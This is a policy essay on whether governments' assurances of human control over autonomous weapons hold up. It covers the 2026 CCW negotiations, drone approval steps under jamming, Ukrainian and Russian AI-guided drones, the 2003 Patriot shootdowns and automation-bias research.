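Other writers reply that critics should look at the whole process of planning an attack, not just the operator's last few seconds. Merel Ekelhof made this case in a 2019 article about how armed forces plan their attacks, and Britain and Australia argued something similar in papers for the CCW talks in 2018 and 2019. By the time a pilot releases a bomb, other people have tested the weapon, written the rules of engagement, chosen the target and estimated the risk to civilians. The pilot may see only a set of coordinates. If this arrangement counts as human control, an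 autonomous weapon could be under human control too.

The brigade could say the same about its munition. Engineers tested the camera on tractors and lorries as well as tanks. The rules of engagement allowed attacks on only one type of tank. Intelligence officers reported that the villagers had left, and the commander chose thirty minutes because nobody could drive in from the nearest inhabited village in that time. Each of these decisions changes what the munition can hit. Someone who only watched the launch crew would miss most of the brigade's control.

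The planners' control depended on what they believed about the valley. Refugees might arrive on tractors by a track that was not on the map. The tank's crew might climb out and surrender, or friendly troops might capture the tank. Nobody can respond to any of this after launch. Earlier control therefore works only while the facts behind the plan stay true, which is more likely when the attack is limited in time and area. Little is likely to change in an empty valley in thirty minutes. If the brigade sent the same munition over a whole district for six hours, the same planning would give it much less control.

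Bode and Watts's argument suggests a different risk. If the thirty-minute flights go well, the next brigade may ask for an hour, and the one after that for a wider area with a few farms in it. Each step would look small compared with what everyone already accepts. After some years, officials could be using "human control" to describe the six-hour hunt without changing the written policy.

The two views are compatible. People can exercise real control before launch, and the amount that seems sufficient can still shrink over time. A written limit that outsiders can compare with later practice would slow that change. A government that bases its assurance of human control on planning before launch should be able to say how long its munitions may search, over what area, and how many recognition errors it will tolerate. If it names no limits, nobody can tell whether the standard has weakened.

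### What states agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that a review conference in December 2016 decided to set up the Group of Governmental Experts. By 2019 the group had agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. But it left the main question open, saying that the type and degree of human involvement needed more clarification.

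In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the group the more concrete task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). These elements would form the basis of an agreement that might or might not become law. The group worked through successive drafts by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. In September 2025 delegates debated what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The phrase combined the American term "judgment", the campaigners' term "control" and the British term "context-appropriate".

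The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, which Aurel Sari analyses in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The text excludes attacks in which the people who plan or carry them out decide on the specific target and the timing, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

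The brigade's munition clearly fits this description. A semi-autonomous weapon might also fit it if the weapon times its own shots at a formation the operator selected, since no person decided the timing.

Sari points to a late change in the wording. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had described a "functionally integrated combination", but the final version only requires the parts to be "operating together". The chair said the meaning was the same. Sari doubts it, because in a military network one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may process the data, and a third unit may fire. The new wording could treat the sensor and the program as parts of the weapon. If he is right, the new wording would cover some targeting software that the Pentagon's directive may leave out.

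The report's measures are close to the ICRC and SIPRI scheme. As 日本時事新聞 summarises them, states should use these weapons under responsible human command and control, and set suitable limits on the operation's scale, target types, duration and area. People should be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. States should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly.

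Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version also dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Roff and Moyes had asked for much the same qualities in 2016. The ICRC complained that a ban on weapons with unpredictable behaviour had wide support but was left out, and that the group had done little more than restate general principles of existing law.

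A preparatory meeting the following week showed how differently states understood what they had just agreed. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial machine transcript, records Austria's protest that a few delegations had proposed important changes at the last minute. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Russia said that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but that each state should decide on its forms and methods. If each state may choose what counts as control, it is hard to see how any weapon could breach the standard.

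### The November conference

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, decides by majority. On 29 October 2026 it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞.

The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several plans for what the expert group should do next.

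| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 a year |
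| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 a year |

The American working paper argued that states could revise a non-binding document more easily as technology changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states wanted delegates to settle the remaining disputes during the negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions.

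Early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a writer who favours a treaty. The majority then made concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts, and later just an "instrument". At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

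Under the adopted mandate, the expert group must work out how existing law applies to these weapons and whether states need to codify or develop it. The group must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether it should be a binding protocol. It next meets on 1 March 2027. The group has to adopt its report by consensus, so any party can block a recommendation.

Reports agree more about the result than about who opposed binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relaying a Swiss broadcaster, names the United States and Russia. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, adds Israel and puts the number of supporters at around 100. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South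 Korea and Turkey as opponents. But it also says that European and NATO states, along with China, supported a new protocol or were open to one. These claims are hard to reconcile, so anyone assessing Britain's position should check what its delegation said at the conference.

Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. The new mandate is a step forward in one respect, since the group will now draft an instrument rather than just its elements. But the states that resisted binding rules in 2026 can still block them in 2028.

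### Which standard to apply

An official assurance should first be checked against the government's own wording. A promise of a human in the loop requires a person to approve every attack, while a promise of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not. A weapon without that approval step may still fail the test of meaningful human control. Critics can then say that the government's policy is too weak, but if the government never accepted that test, it has not misled anyone by failing it.

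The measures of September 2026 are a good second test for an assurance too vague to check. The United States, Russia, China and Britain allowed the group to adopt them by consensus, and the November conference endorsed them. They are not binding, and states can disagree about which limits are "suitable". But an investigator can use them to ask what the weapon may attack, for how long, over what area, and whether anyone can switch it off. Britain "warmly" welcomed the report, although its own 2022 policy sets no limit on time or area.

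The ICRC and SIPRI scheme then helps the investigator with the details, particularly the surroundings in which the weapon is used. The brigade's munition already has limits on target, time and area. The investigator would still want to know who checked that the valley was empty and when, and why the brigade could not fit a link to call the munition back.

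## Finding the human decision in the weapon's design

The brigade's munition has no link to its operators, so it cannot wait for anyone's approval. Many drones do have a link, often with live video. A pilot at the screen does not prove human control, though an official can cite her as proof, because she may be watching an attack that would go ahead without her. To check, a reader can look for the approval step, where a person must consent before the weapon can attack, and ask what would happen if nobody consented.

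Governments publish few technical details about their weapons. Test conditions, sales brochures, interviews and wreckage can still reveal a good deal.

### Built in or only a setting

An approval step is most secure when the weapon cannot work without it. A drone with no software for finding or following targets needs a pilot to steer it all the way, so it cannot pick a target the pilot has not chosen. Many newer weapons can find and follow a target by themselves, and their approval step is only a software setting that makes them wait for a signal before they attack. In other cases, the weapon would attack without approval, and the step exists only as an order to the crew not to let it.

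An official could truthfully say of any of these weapons that a person approves every attack, but the weapons differ in how easily that approval can be removed. A hand-steered drone needs new equipment to replace its pilot. If a setting requires the approval, an update or a menu choice can remove it, and if only an order requires it, a one-sentence change to the order is enough.

The wording of a description often shows that human approval is a setting that can be changed. A brochure that lists "autonomous" and "manual" modes may describe a weapon that needs approval in only one of them, as with the mode switches on ships' guns. If a description says the operator "can" confirm the target, rather than "must", the weapon may be able to fire without confirmation.

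### When the link fails

Cutting the link between the weapon and its pilot is a good test, because it shows what the weapon does when no person can take part. If the weapon turns back or lands, it does need a person's approval to attack. If it carries on, as some Ukrainian drones do, a person has selected the target only if the pilot picked it before the link failed.

Descriptions of the same behaviour can sound quite different. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, from a Ukrainian news agency, quotes an expert who says it is too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons because the operator will still be needed. He then explains that an operator can guide a drone to the target's area and that, if contact is lost, the drone searches for the target and identifies it on its own. If the drone then attacks what it finds, it is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, even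 though an operator guided it to the area.

It also matters whether the weapon needs a signal to attack or attacks unless it receives a signal to stop. Suppose a supervisor has ten seconds to veto each attack by radio. If the enemy jams the radio, the weapon receives no veto and attacks, just as it would if the supervisor had agreed. The supervisor has gone from being on the loop to being out of it, although nobody changed the weapon's settings. An assurance that "an operator can always intervene" should therefore come with an explanation of what the weapon does when the operator can't.

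### What one approval covers

A person may approve an attack on a single vehicle on a screen, or on everything of a certain type in a certain area. Ukraine's Hornet drones seem to work the second way. They can identify and track targets autonomously after being launched towards a designated area, as Teslova (2026) reports in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes, said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them.

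If nobody confirms those targets later, the launch order is the only approval, and one order could lead to hundreds of strikes on vehicles nobody had seen. The people who gave it would know the area and the types of target, much as the brigade did in its valley.

The time between the approval and the strike also matters, because the facts behind the approval can change. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, but needs more than an hour and a half to cover 100 miles.

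### Whether an update can remove the step

A drone that locks onto a target chosen by its pilot can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that chooses its own target. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out that the two differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. A photograph or a parts list therefore cannot show that a person must approve the target. Inspecting the software could show this, but only for the version inspected.

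The Pentagon has also separated the autonomy software of its new uncrewed jets from the airframes, and one of the jets, the YFQ-44A, has switched between two companies' programs in mid-flight, according to Hindustan Times. A statement about human control of the aircraft is therefore incomplete unless it covers every program the aircraft may carry. Switching programs does not mean that either one attacks without approval, and the Air Force calls the jets semi-autonomous.

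Arms control inspectors once had to distinguish between two Soviet-designed missiles that looked identical from the outside, because the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how experts built equipment that told the missiles apart by their neutron signatures. Other experts can repeat such physical measurements, but Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes from AI systems in advance. An approval step is easier to check than a whole AI system's behaviour, because an inspector can withhold consent and see whether the weapon attacks. However, nobody can repeat that test from a distance or after the next update.

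An assurance about a software setting should come with an account of who can change the setting and whether changing it requires new tests.

### Why designers move the decision

Engineers can end up designing out human control for practical reasons. In Ukraine the main reason is jamming. Hindustan Times reports that both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. Without a radio link, a drone has no control signal that the enemy can jam or use to locate its operator. Horowitz expects similar conditions in the Indo-Pacific, where the American military is preparing to fight without reliable communications.

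Delay is another reason for reducing human control. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian drone companies, argues in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that machines decide in microseconds while human control "takes minutes, hours and sometimes days". He has a commercial interest in the argument, and his comparison overstates the delay when a pilot is already watching the target. It is more convincing when a request has to go up a chain of command.

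Operators also have less time to judge each attack when they control more weapons. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a swarm of more than 200 drones and said a single soldier controlled it, though nobody has independently verified the claim. If that soldier spent ten seconds approving each drone's attack, 200 approvals would take over half an hour.

Jamming can greatly reduce the number of hits from drones that need live approval to attack. Suppose the link works 60% of the time at the moment of attack. Out of 100 drones that reach their targets, at most 60 can attack, because approval can't reach the other 40. If all 60 are approved and 80% of them hit, the result is 48 hits. At that rate, a commander who wants 60 hits must send 125 drones, compared with 75 if the link were perfect or the drones didn't need one.

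The designer can respond in several ways. The figures for a better link and for earlier approval below are also only illustrations.

| Response | Most attacks completed out of 100 | What the person decides | Effect on a promise of a human in the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept aborted missions | 60 | Each attack, as it happens | The promise holds |
| Improve the link so that it works 85% of the time | 85 | Each attack, as it happens | The promise holds |
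| Take approval earlier, where the link works 90% of the time | 90 | An attack on a particular target, some time before the strike | The promise holds for that target, but nobody may be able to cancel |
| Let the machine decide | 100 | Where and when to launch | The promise is false |

Better links are an option. Russia turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no one can jam, and then to networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Cables can break or be cut, however, as Schneider's guest Horowitz noted. A drone that can circle and wait also has a better chance of getting through than in the simple calculation. With two independent chances at a 60% link, it would get through 84% of the time, but the chances are rarely independent, because a jammer beside the target will probably still be there on the second pass.

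Getting approval before the link fails is the hardest response to judge. If the pilot marks one tank and the drone can attack only that tank, a person has approved that attack. If the pilot approves "tanks in this wood", no person has approved any particular attack, and the system belongs in the last row of the table. Officials may describe both cases as a human decision made before the link failed.

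The calculation also shows whether a requirement is compatible with live approval. If a military expects the link to work 60% of the time and demands that 90% of attacks succeed, a weapon that needs live approval cannot meet the requirement. Some solicitations require the weapon to attack with no link, which rules out live approval. But a test that counts an aborted attack as correct behaviour is good evidence that the military means to keep the approval step.

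### Ukraine's guided drones

Ukraine has the most visible experience with early approval, usually in the form of terminal guidance. A pilot finds and marks a target, and software flies the last stretch even if jamming cuts the link. AI-guided drones of this generation had a "human in the loop" safety switch that required a pilot to confirm the target in real time, according to Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*, which relays a New York Times investigation.

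NPR watched a test by one of Azhnyuk's companies, The Fourth Law. A pilot steered the drone with a control stick, selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on. He let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The software takes over for the last 500 metres. The head of the test team said humans select the target. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use the model.

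That demonstration supports a claim that a human selected the target, but it does not show that the drone needs a human to do so. Azhnyuk told NPR that such technology lets a user navigate, fly towards a target or "choose a target autonomously". He also said it was "not unthinkable" that drones would choose their own targets some years from now. The first remark seems to describe what the technology can do in general, and the second what he expects his industry to field.

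Even when a pilot marks the target, the software may have found it. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, quotes an enthusiastic description of software that spots a target from a kilometre away and draws a box around it, although the pilot may not see the target. A pilot who accepts the box has approved an attack, but is relying on the software's identification of the target.

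Use of terminal guidance is growing quickly. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The press accounts give no starting number, so the share of strikes that are AI-guided can't be worked out from them. Cost is unlikely to hold the technology back. The Fourth Law says its module starts at $150 and, by the company's own estimate, raises hit rates two to five times.

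The ministry and Brave1, its defence technology agency, also ran a trial of guidance modules. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. According to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven companies passed and received recommendations for purchase.

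The drones were tested under these conditions to measure how well they could finish an attack alone. The press accounts mention no test of whether a drone would attack without the pilot confirming a target. Defense Daily quotes the ministry as saying that each drone had to "detect and acquire" its target, which leaves unclear how much of the choice was the pilot's. The ministry's assurance is that a human decides whether to use the technology, and RBC-Ukraine reports that soldiers will make that decision for particular missions. That assurance would still be true if a soldier only turned the function on and the drone chose which vehicle to attack.

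Other systems automate more of the attack. Haqqin.az, an Azerbaijani news site relaying the New York Times, reports that Ukraine's Bumblebee drones had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025. It says that drones with such software can now operate without an operator as they take off, navigate to the attack area, and recognise, track and pursue targets up to the final strike. That list covers almost every function of an attack, but it does not establish whether a person must approve the target along the way, which a reader needs to know.

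24 Kanal, a Ukrainian broadcaster relaying New Scientist and Ars Technica, reports that Ukraine's current rules effectively forbid AI to make the final decision to strike. Major Danylo Polozhukho of the 21st unmanned systems regiment said that his soldiers do not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator, but he cannot speak for whoever launches Hornets. The Hornet reports fit the rule only if somebody confirms each target before the strike, or if the rule treats the launch as the final decision.

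Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until the summer of 2026, said in July that Ukraine's forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). He has also argued that Ukraine should develop such weapons first and regulate them afterwards, as Prensa Libre reports in *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*. He no longer speaks for the government, but his account of the tests suggests that the rule may not cover experiments, or that it has exceptions.

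Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the head of the drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist that about two years earlier Ukraine had launched ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode near Bakhmut. He said they flew to an area and attacked whatever they found, with no link to an operator and no video feed. By his account, piloted drones then inspected the area and found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) rightly treats the story as the manufacturer's assertion. Nobody has published footage, and the soldiers could have died in many other ways. 24 Kanal adds that the experiment was not repeated because of the rules.

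### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The best public evidence for an attack without an approval step concerns a Russian drone. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian specialists who examined its wreckage and that of similar drones told the New York Times that nobody had been flying it. Meduza sets out their reasons:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
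- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- The drones carried small Nvidia computers without encryption. Experts could read the terrain images stored for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of target the drones could recognise and attack.

The missing antennas are the strongest evidence against live approval, since a drone that cannot receive a signal cannot receive approval in flight. Radio silence is weaker evidence by itself, because a drone can receive without transmitting. The code is evidence about who chose the target. Together they make a good case, though it comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. The reporters saw and photographed computers from two drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

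It is less clear how much the drone decided. Meduza reports that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, where the drone picks its final target, such as the propane tanks. Hindustan Times writes that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. If the petrol station was the target, Russia could argue that a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit it. Antena 3 reports that the computers could also recognise petrol stations, which would let a drone choose the station as well as the tank.

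Whichever account is right, nobody could call the drone off. Hindustan Times reports that it missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there.

### South Korea's SGR-A1

The SGR-A1 is a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin, a South Korean company, unveiled in 2006 for use near the border with North Korea. It uses cameras to detect and track intruders. In 2007 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum quoted one of the company's engineers as saying that a human should make the final decision to shoot. The same article said the gun had an automatic mode in which it could make that decision itself. In 2010, while South Korea was testing the guns on the border, a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the guns could watch for intruders automatically but could not fire automatically.

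Both accounts could be true. The company might have removed the automatic mode before delivery, which would build the approval step into the gun. It might instead have locked the mode on the guns at the border, in which case an update could remove the approval step. Or "cannot fire" might have meant that the rules did not allow it, and the approval step would then exist only in orders. The public statements do not show which of these South Korea had.

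A fixed gun can have a wired connection to its operators, so jamming cannot be the reason for an automatic mode. Designers could require live approval, and few attacks would fail as a result. If the gun can still fire without approval, the reason is more likely to be the need to fire quickly or a shortage of guards, and an official should be able to say which.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, the small Turkish attack drone from the previous section, became famous as possibly the first autonomous weapon to attack people. The claim is based on a few sentences in the 2021 report of the UN panel of experts on Libya. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating fighters and convoys in 2020. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operators, a capability it called "fire, forget and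 find".

This wording is less definite than many of the headlines that followed. It describes how the weapons were programmed, but does not identify any attack that a Kargu-2 carried out alone or explain how the panel knew which mode the drone was in. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have one, and a pilot may be using that link to control it.

The manufacturer, STM, advertised an autonomous mode and later insisted on the role of an operator. Both claims can be true, because the drone could have had such a mode without anyone using it in Libya. "Autonomous" in a brochure may also refer to navigation or to following a target that a person has marked. But STM had reason to stress autonomy when it was looking for customers, and to stress the operator after the UN linked its drone to killer robots. Neither statement is good evidence of what happened in March 2020.

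The drone's software and its flight record would be better evidence, since the record would show whether anyone had marked a target before the drone attacked. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered some of this from an unencrypted computer. If a manufacturer encrypted its computers, investigators would have little evidence beyond its brochure.

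## Testing whether the operator has the time and information to decide

Even a complete flight record would show only that somebody approved a target before the attack, not whether that person had any real chance of noticing a mistake. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

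Operators can approve actions without thinking, even when a system can't proceed without their approval. An opinion article, Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), gives the example of a radiation therapy machine that kept stopping with poorly explained error messages. Operators had to press P to continue the treatment, and because they did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, it soon became a habit. One operator restarted the machine several times and gave repeated overdoses without knowing it.

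An investigator who wants to know whether an approval step does any work can check four things:

- **Time.** How many seconds does the operator have for each decision, at the busiest moments as well as on average?
- **Independent information.** Can the operator see any evidence that did not come from the system making the recommendation?
- **Freedom to refuse.** What happens to the operator and the mission if the operator says no, or asks for more time?
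- **Refusals.** How often do operators say no, and how often should they?

### A time budget

Anyone who knows how many weapons an operator handles can roughly estimate the time available for each decision. Suppose a unit runs 40 armed uncrewed vehicles and each one finds something to attack six times an hour. If a person must approve every attack, the unit faces 240 decisions an hour, which gives a single operator 15 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the unit needs two operators working without a pause.

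Two operators would have to spend the whole of every hour on checks, which nobody can do for long. With three operators, each would still spend 40 minutes of every hour on checks. Targets also tend to arrive together. If a convoy comes into view and the autonomous vehicles send twelve requests in one minute, two operators have ten seconds for each request, whatever the hourly average.

The unit could add operators, use fewer vehicles or let requests wait. It could also save time in ways that break a promise to keep a human in the loop. It might send only the doubtful cases to a person and let the others proceed without anyone's approval. Or it might let an operator approve twelve attacks with one click, which is hard to count as a separate decision on each attack.

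The time an operator needs depends on the decision. Fifteen seconds may be enough to confirm that a vehicle on open ground is a tank, if the video is clear, but it is far too short to find out who lives in a house. The best evidence would be a trial measuring how long trained operators need to catch mistakes the testers planted.

### What gets past a reviewer

More time helps only if reviewers use it to find errors. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a system nominates 1,000 targets, that 10% of them are wrong, and that reviewers approve 98% of the correct ones. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the share of wrong nominations they catch.

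| | No review | Reviewer catches 20% of wrong targets | Reviewer catches 80% of wrong targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct targets approved | 900 | 882 | 882 |
| Wrong targets approved | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 10% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Nominations refused | 0 | 38 | 98 |

The first reviewer leaves 80 wrong targets among the 962 approved, which is hardly better than having no reviewer. The second leaves 20 among 902. The unit with 40 vehicles would produce 24 wrong nominations an hour, of which the first reviewer would approve about 19 and the second about five.

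A refusal rate is useful evidence only alongside an estimate of how often the system is wrong. If reviewers refused just 10 of these 1,000 nominations, they must have approved at least 90 wrong ones, even if every refusal was justified. A high rate proves less, because a reviewer who refused 98 nominations at random would match the refusal rate of the careful reviewer in the table, but about 10% of the approved targets would still be wrong. Investigators therefore need to know which nominations the reviewers refused as well as how many.

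### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Both friendly-fire incidents that Bode cites from the invasion of Iraq involved the Patriot, an American air and missile defence system. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described it as having "automated operations" with "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. An override by itself only puts a person on the loop. In the first incident, though, the crew did decide to fire.

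The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. Late on 22 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent the signal used to identify friendly aircraft and received no reply. They fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

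The crew had about one minute to decide, which is four times as long as the operator in the first illustration. But they had very little with which to challenge the symbol on the screen:

- The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The descending Tornado fitted them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
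- The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The crew's training also made refusal less likely. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have seemed dangerous to people who believed a missile was about to hit them.

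U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. It blamed the Tornado's faulty equipment and said that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted those rules among the causes. An assurance that operators followed procedure is therefore weak evidence of human control if the procedure was to trust the machine.

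On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the system had mistaken one of the two aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile. It also found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles in a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so even a rare error was likely to kill someone on the coalition side.

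The Army noticed a related problem with the officers who controlled Patriot fire. For twelve years it had trained them to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied", according to a briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on his more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems as an Army engineering psychologist. He argues that when a crew has had too little training, the equipment it operates is in effect "fully automated" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

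Automation also had benefits. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of the nine missile interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. A slower system might have let some through. Even so, the panel recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It expected future wars to be harder because crews would have to deal with missiles and aircraft at the same time.

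### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents have many causes, so it is difficult to tell how much automation bias contributed. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tried to isolate its effect in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each did ten more, with either ten or seven seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

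Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge and experience of AI. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to a peak of 25% as scores increased, and then fell to 16% for people with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. This fits their data, but the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The rate of changed answers is therefore a better measure of how readily people defer to advice than of how often deferring leads them into error.

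*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later measured those errors by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Looking only at wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

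This is encouraging evidence about military education, though it doesn't show that the education caused the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. The adjusted estimate accounts for practice scores, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

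Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. They put it at about 45% of trials in both groups, and conclude that people discount correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. The figure is probably too high because they counted only people who changed their answer as following advice, so they seem to have counted some who were right from the start as rejecting correct advice.

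Neither experiment closely resembles a targeting cell. No lives were at stake, and the work lasted minutes rather than a twelve-hour shift. The participants also identified each aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, whereas someone reviewing a machine's list of targets sees the machine's answer first, which probably makes it harder to disagree.

A reliable machine can also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Good test results for the machine therefore do not show that the person checking it is still paying attention.

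### Lavender

The best-known allegation of hurried approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also reported that officers spent about 20 seconds checking a target before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine targets independently.

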